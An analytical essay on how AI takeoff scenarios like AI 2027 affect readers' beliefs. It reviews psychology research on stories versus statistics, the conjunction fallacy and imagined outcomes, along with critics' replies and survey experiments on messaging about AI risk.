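How long the change lasts depends partly on memory. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) had 985 people guess the chance that a randomly chosen review of an invented product was positive. Without more information, 50% was a reasonable guess. For one product, each person saw a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they read a detailed account of a single review, and for a third they learned nothing more. In one of the accounts, Justin gets stale fish, sushi that falls apart and a rude waiter, and vows not to return to the restaurant. People guessed immediately and again a day later, and accurate guesses gave them a better chance of winning $30.

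One detailed review may look like much weaker evidence than 13 reviews, but in this set-up it isn't necessarily. If every share of positive reviews is equally likely at the start, and the product has a great many reviews, the right estimate after seeing a sample is:

(positive reviews seen + 1) / (reviews seen + 2)

Four positive reviews out of 13 give 5/15, or one in three, and a single negative review also gives one in three. Participants' first guesses were, on average, close to the values this kind of calculation gives. The effects of the two kinds of information diverged only overnight. In the results below, a belief shift is the average distance people moved from 50% in the direction of the evidence.

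| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift straight away | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Belief shift a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| People who recalled which kind of information they saw, and whether it was positive | 27% | 61% |

The statistic was slightly more persuasive than the story at first, but less than half as persuasive the next day. In the abstract of the 2024 published version, Graeber and colleagues report that statistics lost 73% of their effect on beliefs and stories lost 32%.

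Only 7% of people recalled the exact statistic, while 45% mentioned details of the story without prompting. Most of the difference between statistics and stories came from people who had forgotten the statistic altogether. Among those who correctly remembered what kind of information they had seen and which way it pointed, statistics and stories held up about equally well.

Graeber and colleagues explain this by interference, meaning that similar memories get in each other's way. "4 of 13" is easy to mix up with "9 of 15", but a story about a particular person, such as Justin, is more distinctive. The advantage of stories grew as the number of products people had to keep track of rose from one to three to six. Stories that resembled one another also lost more of their effect. Emotion seems to have mattered less, since people still remembered 49% of the stories written in a neutral tone. Asking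 people to imagine a typical review to go with a statistic made the statistic no more convincing at the time, but its effect lasted better.

AI forecasts are very prone to interference in memory. Someone who follows the news will have seen the dates 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2034 attached to coding, AGI and superintelligence in various combinations, and these are about as easy to confuse as review counts. A detailed story about a Chinese theft and a leaked memo is much more distinctive. If the interference explanation is right, this advantage should shrink as more scenarios with similar plots appear.

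The comparison with AI is limited because Justin's review was drawn at random from all the reviews of that restaurant, which made it evidence about the others, while *AI 2027* is not a random draw from possible futures. It can teach readers about its authors' views and reasons, but the events in it are not observations. A reader who remembers the plot as a data point has learned something false from a story, the form that lasts best in memory.

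A later experiment by Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) suggests that this happens easily. It tested what people believed once they knew that the information they had received was irrelevant. Bare numbers then hardly changed their beliefs, but stories still did. People were more confident after a false story than after a false number, even though their answers were less accurate. The effect also appeared among people who said the story had not influenced them, so asking readers whether *AI 2027* changed their minds is a poor way to find out.

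### When statistics persuade better

Stories are not always more persuasive than statistics, even in the short run. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard pooled experiments in which some people received a story and others didn't. On average, the stories shifted beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour slightly in the direction they implied. This shows that stories persuade, but not that they persuade better than numbers would have, because most comparison groups got no competing evidence.

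In a 2015 meta-analysis of persuasion research, much of it about health, Simon Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had a stronger effect than stories on beliefs and attitudes, but a weaker effect on what people intended to do. A 2020 meta-analysis by Traci Freling and colleagues found that the result depended on how emotionally involved people were. Statistics were generally more persuasive when people had little at stake, while anecdotes were more persuasive when the issue was a severe threat, concerned health or affected people personally.

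These findings have conflicting implications for AI takeoff. When AI will automate research is a matter of belief, so the findings of Zebregs and colleagues suggest that a percentage would persuade readers more than a story. But nearly everyone dies in the race ending of *AI 2027*, and such a severe threat may make the story more persuasive. Perhaps readers will respond more to the numbers if they regard takeoff as an abstract technical question, and more to the story if they feel personally threatened.

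The comparison also depends on when beliefs are measured. An experiment that asks for people's views as soon as they finish reading will miss most of the forgetting that Graeber and colleagues found. In their experiment too, the statistic had the larger effect on beliefs on the first day, so without the later measurement they would have concluded that numbers were at least as persuasive as stories.

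A 2020 study of climate fiction by Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues is probably the closest in subject to an AI scenario. Participants read a short story, either about climate change or about something unrelated, and answered questions about their beliefs and attitudes. The climate stories had small effects in the expected direction immediately after reading, but these were no longer statistically detectable a month later. The experiment could have missed a much smaller remaining effect, but one short story clearly did not produce a large and lasting change.

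*AI 2027* is much longer than those stories, and most of its readers chose to read it. Interviews, arguments and news about AI have also repeatedly reminded them of it. Any lasting effect it has had may be due as much to these reminders as to the reading.

### More detail, higher probability

Memory and absorption can make a story influential without making its events seem likelier. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) deals with likelihood directly. It describes the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a combination of events more likely than one of the events in it. The combination can't be more likely, because whenever it happens, each of its events happens too.

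Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and was deeply concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second, although it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail makes the description a better match for Linda, and people seem to judge the match instead of the probability.

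The same thing happens with forecasts, including those of professionals. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts who made forecasts or plans. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would be suspended. Tversky and Kahneman also asked about other events, in some cases with students.

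| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Average estimate for the event alone | Average estimate for cause and event |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

(The averages are geometric means, which suit estimates that differ by large factors.)

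The forecasters who read about Poland gave an estimate more than three times as high, for something that could only be less likely. Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people naturally ask how likely a breakdown would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded. Suppose that chance is 20%, and an invasion has a 2% chance. The chance of both is only 0.4%, but people have already thought of the 20%, which raises their estimate. If relations also have a 0.1% chance of breaking down without an invasion, the total chance of a breakdown is about 0.5%, slightly more than the 0.4% for a breakdown with an invasion.

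Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely, much as adding a cause does. In another problem, a businessman with a conviction for smuggling is under police investigation. Some students considered the possibility that he had killed one of his employees, and others that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". Of those given the motive, 50% thought the killing more likely than that he was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those not given it. Tversky and Kahneman found that the effect is strongest when the motive is plausible but wouldn't have occurred to people by themselves. "An AI kills almost everyone" is a claim without a motive, and *AI 2027* provides one. Its readers may well find the killing easier to believe than people who read only the claim, even though an AI killing people for one particular reason can't be more likely than an AI killing people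 for any reason.

Expertise only partly protects people from misjudging likelihood. When Tversky and Kahneman asked doctors to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, in an average of 91% of answers the doctors ranked a combination of a common symptom and a rare one above the rare one alone. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better on the Linda problem only when the question made the comparison obvious, and even then 36% got it wrong.

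Wording helps more in some problems. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. Wrongly, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When the researchers asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, the error rate fell to 25%, and to 11% among students who also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Gerd Gigerenzer, one of the psychologists behind the rain survey, argues more broadly from such results that many supposed biases disappear when people get frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins summarises it in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. The heart attack results support him up to a point. But a takeoff is a single event, and readers of a scenario don't normally picture a hundred futures and count the ones that match.

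### Ten likely steps

*AI 2027* acknowledges that its exact plot is extremely unlikely, since every added claim lowers the chance of the whole. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Someone who judges the story by how believable each step feels will be far too confident in it.

The calculation only works if each 80% is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If each step is 80% likely on its own, the chance of all ten could be anywhere from 0 to 80%, depending on how they are connected. In a takeoff they would be connected quite closely. If AI automates coding in 2027, for example, it is much more likely to automate research in 2028. A critic who estimates each step as if the earlier ones hadn't changed the world, and then multiplies, can easily get an answer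 that is far too low.

Even if the 11% is correct, it is only the chance of that particular plot. Suppose the story illustrates the claim that AI will take control from humans. Four of its ten steps might be incidental, such as who wins an election or which company is in the lead. If these four don't affect the rest, only the other six matter, and the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. AI might also take control in some way that the story doesn't mention. If there were eight such ways, each with a 3% chance and no two of which could happen together, they would add 24 percentage points.

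| What has to happen | Chance |
|---|---|
| All ten steps of the story | 11% |
| The six steps that lead to AI taking control | 26% |
| Those six steps, or any of the eight other routes | 50% |

A forecaster with these beliefs could say that her story will almost certainly not come true, but that the outcome it describes has an even chance of happening. These numbers are invented, and the total would stay close to 26% if there were fewer routes or if they were less likely. But the broad outcome is always at least as likely as any one story that leads to it, so the absurd specificity of a plot is not a good argument against the general claim.

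A better argument would target something that every route has in common. If AI can take control only with goals its makers did not intend, and the chance of its having such goals is 10%, then takeover is at most 10% likely, no matter how many routes there are. The rule doesn't help believers much either, because a story with a one-in-a-million chance shows only that takeover is at least that likely.

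Stories also tend to make an outcome seem more likely if it follows from a chain of likely steps than if it could come about in many unlikely ways, as Tversky and Kahneman noted. AI progress could stall because of a war over chips, a shortage of electricity, a financial crash, new laws or research that stops producing gains. Each of these may be too unlikely to make a convincing scenario, but ten independent obstacles with a 7% chance each give a 52% chance that at least one occurs. A person who compares a smooth story of takeoff with any single story of delay will probably find the first more believable, even if delay in some form is more likely.

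### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an outcome can be enough to make it seem more likely, so a plot may not need much detail to have this effect. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students were more likely to predict a win for the candidate whose victory they had imagined. Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

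Imagining a result gave the students no new information about the race. If Carter's chances were better than people had thought, Ford's were worse, so at least one group must have shifted in the wrong direction.

Imagining an event can change what people do as well as how likely they think it is. In experiments published in 1982, Larry Gregory and colleagues had people imagine winning a contest or being arrested. Those people came to think the event they had imagined was more likely to happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

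Asking people to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely, if imagining it is hard. In a 1991 study, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had been assertive. Those who had to find 12 rated themselves as less assertive than those who had to find 6, apparently because finding 12 was difficult. If the same applies to forecasts, one fluent story about AI takeover might make it seem more likely, while asking readers to think of a dozen ways it could happen could make it seem less likely.

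The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent many years scoring experts' political forecasts, had experts work through detailed scenarios of several different futures. The futures were mutually exclusive and covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to 1. After the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to more than 1. Each future had become more believable to them as they considered it, and they had not lowered the probabilities of the others to compensate.

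For example, a reader might start by giving a 30% chance to AGI by 2030, 40% to AGI later this century and 30% to no AGI this century. She then reads a good story about each future, and each story raises her estimate for that future by 10 points, to 40%, 50% and 40%. These add up to 130%. Scaled back to 100%, they are about 31%, 38% and 31%, which is close to where she started. If she had read only the first story, she would have ended up with 40% for AGI by 2030 and might never have noticed the error.

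CXO Advisory, an investment research site that summarised Tetlock's book, lists this problem as the danger of open-mindedness. Tetlock called the experts most willing to consider other possibilities foxes, and those committed to one big idea hedgehogs. Foxes were generally the better forecasters. When events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount they should have, and hedgehogs by only 19%, according to Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Willingness to change one's mind is valuable when there is new evidence, but it is a weakness when the only new thing is a well-written story. Readers who pride themselves on taking strange ideas seriously should probably worry about this more than others.

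### Correcting an error or creating one

The same psychology is also an argument for using scenarios. If people judge likelihood by how easily they can picture something, they will underestimate futures they have never pictured. They are likely to underestimate AI takeoff, because nobody has lived through it and most people are bad at extrapolating fast growth. Someone who gives takeoff almost no chance because they can't picture it already has a distorted estimate, and a story that raises it could make it more accurate.

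The Poland result is consistent with this reading. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Perhaps those asked only about a breakdown in relations couldn't think of a way for it to happen, and those who read about Poland realised that there was one. If so, the 0.14% estimate was too low, and the scenario helped its readers. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

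According to Collins, Tetlock's experts nearly always estimated odds as if their own understanding of the world were correct. Suppose an economist is 80% sure that AI will progress slowly, and thinks AGI by 2030 has a 2% chance if so. She gives a rival view the remaining 20%, and thinks AGI by 2030 has a 40% chance if that view is right. Her overall estimate should be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40%, or 9.6%, but if she considers only her own view, she will say 2%. A scenario that follows the rival view through to 2030 could remind her to include that view in her estimate, without changing her mind about which view is right.

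The evidence that imagining can mislead people is stronger than the evidence that it corrects them. Some of the effects described above must be errors, because Carter and Ford could not both have become likelier to win, probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and a story that people know to be irrelevant shouldn't change their judgement. Imagining could plausibly correct people's judgements too, but most of the experiments above weren't designed to detect that.

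Researchers could separate the two by giving some readers a full scenario and others a plain list of the same causes and steps. If readers had simply overlooked a route, the list should change their beliefs roughly as much as the story does. If only the story changes their beliefs, its vividness is causing the change. Researchers could also vary details that carry no evidence, such as names and dialogue. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which such details systematically changed people's beliefs, so a shift after reading a scenario doesn't necessarily mean that readers have learned something.

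Another test would use readers who already know the route a scenario describes. If the scenario works by reminding people of that route, it should have little effect on these readers. The oil question is a rough version of this test, because hardly any forecaster needs reminding that people use less oil when the price rises sharply. Adding the price rise had a smaller effect than adding Poland, which fits the reminder explanation. But it still raised the average estimate by more than half, so it probably did more than remind people.

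The most convincing test would be accuracy. Researchers could give forecasters many questions about AI that will have answers within a year or two, and have a random half of the forecasters read a scenario first. If the scenario raises the average estimate from 10% to 20% and about 20 of every 100 events then happen, reading it corrected an error. If about 10 happen, it created one. This would need a lot of questions, especially about rare events. The United States and the Soviet Union did not suspend relations in 1983, but that hardly shows which group of forecasters was closer, because an event with a 0.47% chance should happen about once in 210 tries, and one with a 0.14% chance about once in 710.

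## What AI scenarios have changed in public debate and attitudes

Website visits and video views indicate how many people came across *AI 2027*, and critics' replies indicate whether it gave them something useful to argue with. Neither is enough to establish that it changed readers' minds, because people who already worried about AI were more likely to look it up. To separate a text's effect from the kind of reader it attracts, researchers have to randomly assign what people read. Several have done this with messages about AI risk, mostly using headlines and short articles.

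### Readers and viewers

A few weeks after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that almost a million people had visited the scenario's website and another 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members had also appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and with the conservative host Glenn Beck, and given talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists.

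Fewer than a million of the million visitors read the story, since the count includes people who closed the page after one paragraph as well as those who read both endings and all five supplements. It also leaves out people who came across the story elsewhere, for example in a page-by-page recap on YouTube that drew 575 comments. Those viewers got the plot without the expandable boxes that explain how uncertain it is, and much of the later press coverage misreported the date.

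Lifland told AXRP that the attention the scenario received was at roughly the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He thought most of it was positive, including from people who considered the scenario wrong but worth reading.

The most powerful reader of *AI 2027* was probably Vice President J. D. Vance, who wins the 2028 presidential election in the scenario. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. Vance didn't name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, because Douthat had just interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

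The exchange is good evidence that the scenario reached the White House, but it gives little reason to think the scenario changed anything there. Vance had already warned against overregulating AI in a Paris speech that February, two months before the scenario came out.

The reception of *AI 2040: Plan A* is harder to judge. The AI Futures Project does not appear to have published similar early figures for it, and visits would be a poor basis for comparison because the two scenarios have different aims. *AI 2027* was meant to make people take a possibility seriously, which depended largely on reaching many readers, while *AI 2040* makes recommendations to governments, so having a few officials adopt them would matter more than attracting many more readers.

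### Arguments about the forecast

Lifland said the team wanted to give people a concrete starting point so they could say which events they expected to go differently. Several critics did this, and the exchanges were often more precise than the usual argument about whether AI is overhyped.

Steve Newman, a software engineer and blogger, questioned the speed of takeoff. The takeoff supplement estimated that getting to superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help, but in the scenario it takes about one. Newman objected that this requires every part of the research to get much faster. If 5% of the hundred years were work that AI couldn't speed up, that part alone would take five years, no matter how quickly AI did the rest.

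Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that once AI is better than the best human researchers at everything, no task is left that only a human can do. The remaining bottleneck would be computing power for experiments, so he thought Newman's argument needed to focus on that. Greenblatt guessed that the best employees of AI companies get about ten times as much out of computing power as typical ones. If AI surpassed the best humans by two such tenfold gaps, it would get 100 times as much out of the same computing power as they do.

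Nobody knows whether skill can be extrapolated that far. But the dispute had narrowed from whether the predicted takeoff was too fast to the extent to which better research taste can make up for scarce chips, a question researchers could investigate. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that hardly any public research had measured how quickly AI's research taste improves, and he suggested it as a project for newcomers.

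The policy writer Anton Leicht argued that AI progress would slow itself down because successful start-ups turn into corporate service providers, customers use up chips that could have gone into research, and the public turns against the technology. The team accepted all three effects but replied that the intelligence explosion in its scenario takes only about a year and happens mostly inside companies, before most people have used the new systems. Leicht had anticipated this reply, and thought companies would need successful products to keep raising the enormous sums they require. The team thought private demonstrations would keep investors happy for a year, and pointed to Safe Superintelligence, which was valued at $30 billion without having made a product.

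Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of a leading AI data centre by 15–17% or more. The team didn't dispute this but considered it minor, because the computation used for the largest AI models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, growth offsets a 17% cost increase in about six weeks. The team acknowledged that a recession could matter more.

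These exchanges tested the forecast's assumptions, but few people wrote a rival scenario. In the first weeks the team highlighted only one, by a writer called Yitzi, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. Lifland said he was disappointed that there were so few, especially given how much attention *AI 2027* had received.

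Critics of *AI 2027* mostly wrote essays, which people are likely to forget sooner than a story if the research on memory applies here. This hurts public understanding, because readers who know one detailed future have nothing equally vivid to compare it with.

### Is it fiction, and does it feed a race?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long disputed claims that AGI is near, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, not science. He also thought it served as marketing for AI companies, which can raise more money if people believe AGI is imminent.

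Kokotajlo's reply that the events were the team's best guess accurately describes its intentions, but is not evidence that the guesses were good. Dated predictions can be scored, and the team invited sceptics to bet against it. It had confirmed two bets by the time of its first report on the reaction. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Lifland's median forecast was 2030, so by his estimate the team was more likely to lose than win.

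The other bet is a better test of the scenario as a whole. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post *What 2026 looks like*, with a panel to judge in April 2028. He pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right, so the bet is worth taking only if he is at least 89% sure. The team member who announced it joked that these terms were giving money away to Kulveit. Taken literally, the joke implies less than a one-in-nine chance that the new scenario would match the old one's accuracy. Betting on the scenario treats it as a forecast rather than fiction, but someone who expects to lose at those odds isn't claiming much accuracy for it.

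Marcus's point about marketing doesn't depend on whether the forecast is accurate. An investor could read *AI 2027*, ignore the ending in which everyone dies, and conclude that the leading AI company will soon be worth a fortune. Nobody appears to have measured how many investors have read it that way.

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, had a related worry. She argued that the scenario made frightening outcomes look unavoidable and obscured both its assumptions and the points at which people could act, and that this made those outcomes more likely. If each government reads that the other will race, each may conclude that racing is the only safe choice.

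A story about an AI race could make a government either more or less likely to race. Suppose a government values a joint slowdown at 10, slowing down alone at 0, and racing at 6 whatever its rival does. Slowing down is then the better choice only if the government thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to slow down too. If a story lowers that estimate from 70% to 50%, the government will race. But the government may also conclude from the story that racing tends to end in disaster. If that lowers the value of racing to 3, slowing down is the better choice even at 50%.

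*AI 2027* contains both messages, because the United States and China race to develop AI and nearly everyone dies as a result. Vance's answer to Douthat used the kind of reasoning Huang feared, but Vance could easily have given it without reading the scenario.

The front page said that the story was not a recommendation, but even the slowdown ending depends too much on luck to give a government much to copy. Huang's complaint about missing opportunities to act was therefore fair in 2025. *AI 2040* answers it much better, because its whole plot is about what governments could do instead of racing.

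### A scenario and a market fall

In February 2026 another AI scenario appeared to have an effect within a day. The investment newsletter Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. In it, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. Laid-off workers buy less, so other companies cut costs in the same way. Unemployment passes 10%, and American shares lose more than a third of their value. The writers described it as a scenario, not a prediction.

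On the next trading day, Monday 23 February, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by about 1%, and many news reports at least partly blamed the memo. The overall fall is weak evidence that the memo had an effect, because share prices drop that much on many days a year and investors had another obvious reason to sell. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on the Friday, and over the weekend he announced a new global tariff of 15%. IBM's shares fell by about 13%, but Anthropic had just advertised its AI's ability to modernise COBOL, an old programming language that is important to IBM's business.

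The differences between companies are more informative. DoorDash and American Express, which the memo named as victims of AI, fell much further than the market. Tariffs don't easily explain why a food delivery company and a credit card company did so badly on the same day. The memo probably moved some companies' shares, although investors had already been selling for several weeks shares in companies they thought AI might replace.

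Even so, the fall in DoorDash's share price doesn't prove that investors believed the story, since a trader who thought it was nonsense could still have sold because she expected others to panic. The episode is better evidence that a scenario can focus many people's attention at the same time than that it can change what they think will happen in 2028.

### What headlines about catastrophe do

One common objection to stories like *AI 2027* is that they distract people from harm that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms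 or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated various risks.

The table compares people who read about existential risk with the control group. The first results column is from February or May, and the second is from a larger repeat in June.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | June repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
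| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How serious immediate harm would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| How likely immediate harm is (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many would normally produce three or four false positives, so they corrected for this. After the correction, only three changes in the table were statistically reliable: the two increases for catastrophe and the February increase of 0.18 for immediate harm. The drop of 0.42, the only sign of distraction here, just missed the threshold and didn't reappear in the larger experiment.

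Reading five headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was less certain when people used a ten-point scale. The headlines did not reliably make people care less about present harm, which all the groups considered more likely than catastrophe.

The experiments test for distraction in individuals, who can give every risk the top rating. But newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so superintelligence could still crowd out other AI issues there, even if people remain worried about both.

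### Telling people a date

*AI 2027* put an early year in its title, and defenders of that choice thought it made the danger feel urgent. An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gives some reason to doubt that an early date has much effect on its own. According to UC Merced's summary, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), 2,440 American adults either read nothing about timing or read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. In each version, experts predicted that AI could replace people in many professions, from software engineers to nurses.

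Reading any of the three versions made people somewhat more worried about technological unemployment, but an earlier date generally made no difference to that worry. An earlier date also didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Even combined, the three groups did not differ from the control group on policy.

According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a press release about the same study, only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss. The researchers suggested that people may have found 2060 more believable than 2026. That is possible, but the result doesn't show that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did. Both dates could have raised worry by similar amounts relative to the control group, with only one increase large enough to be statistically significant.

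The experiment dates from March 2024, and people may react differently now that they have seen more capable AI. It also tested a short passage about jobs, with no plot and no threat to anyone's life. Still, it suggests that the long argument over whether *AI 2027* should have been called "AI 2029" may have mattered more for the authors' credibility than for public support for regulation.

### Longer texts

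*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as "thinking" or "making decisions", changes readers' opinions. More than 700 people read excerpts from three articles about AI, with or without such language, and it had little or no effect on most opinions. This is mildly reassuring for scenario writers, whose AI characters have wants and plans, though a story in which the AI schemes for years humanizes it far more than a few verbs do.

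To check that reading could change opinions, the researchers gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, the 97 people who passed the reading test viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. The answers on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. This is overwhelming evidence of a change, but it doesn't measure how large the change was.

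The result on safety testing is less certain, even though the corresponding ratio was 37. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which could explain part of the difference. Their questions about humans losing control of AI also changed, and that result was inconclusive. This makes the study less useful for learning about takeoff, because opinions about loss of control are the ones *AI 2027* most obviously tries to change.

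The study also compared the Doomsday group's answers only with that group's earlier ones. People who have just read several pages of warnings may guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. It would have helped to compare their changes with those of people who read the neutral articles, since both groups answered the same questions.

The closest thing to a randomised test of a takeoff scenario is a small survey of AI researchers and engineers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gave each respondent one of four texts at random. One was a vivid excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts rapid progress to superintelligence. The others were the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the risks, Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, and a WIRED article that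 didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no significant effect and no significant difference between the texts. Readers found Russell's argument the most convincing. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another criticized naive extrapolation from a graph.

Stories may still influence experts. Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Comparing the final answers of two groups that small can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. The murder story in Green and Brock's experiments was associated with differences less than half that size, so Field could easily have missed a similar effect.

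Field also had no group that read only the numbers. No published experiment seems yet to have given some people a takeoff scenario and others the forecast behind it, and then compared their beliefs.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

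In an hour, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%. But 61% of people didn't change their answer, and the mean rose by only about 6 points. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each, so the median rose 20 points by moving up one range.

The change depended strongly on how much people had already heard about the subject. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.)

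| Familiarity beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Didn't change it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Newcomers may have moved most because the arguments were new to them. They may also have been more willing to defer to a confident speaker. They also became more confident in their own answers. The experts' 20% is only two people, far too few to suggest that expertise makes people resist the argument.

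The speaker and the moderator ran the survey, and there was no control group. Another 40 people answered the first survey but could not be matched to a second one. If some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the results from the remaining 89 would overstate how persuasive the event was.

The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because the Harvard survey told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. But 93% of the audience also agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls. Because these people chose to attend a talk about human extinction, their responses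 can't show how the general public would react.

### From concern to action

Majorities already support strict rules for AI in polls. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June and found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and respondents can agree with a pollster without having to act on their answers, but there is little room for a scenario to raise support that is already as high as 86%.

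AI ranks far lower when people have to say what matters most. Gallup regularly polls Americans on the country's most important problem, and in spring 2025 climate change had just received 1%. Kokotajlo and colleagues then defended their scenario's prediction that only 4% would name AI in 2027, even with AI that could hack autonomously. They expected companies to keep the most frightening abilities secret, and thought the poll's results were hard to shift even on problems that worry many people. They therefore forecast an upheaval that most of the public would not treat as a priority until very late.

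Polls are also a poor way to look for the direct influence of *AI 2027*. Even if all of its first million visitors had been American adults, they would be about 0.4% of the adult population, or about four people in a survey of 1,000. If the scenario has shifted national opinion, it must have done so mainly through journalists, politicians and conversations, and no poll can separate this indirect influence from the effect of ChatGPT or news about layoffs.

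In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that *AI 2027* has the same problem. They think people avoid thinking about death, don't grasp the exponential growth the scenario describes, and can't relate a takeover to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most.

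The ranking is plausible, and it fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harm. The explanation for *AI 2027* is more speculative, because the message test didn't include the scenario. As further evidence, Trippenbach and colleagues point out that few people search for "AI extinction", and that searches for "AI regulation" rose only after news in August 2025 about suicides linked to chatbots. But someone who had heard about the scenario would more likely have searched for "AI 2027". The researchers work for advocacy and communications organisations, so they have a professional interest in finding messages that mobilise people.

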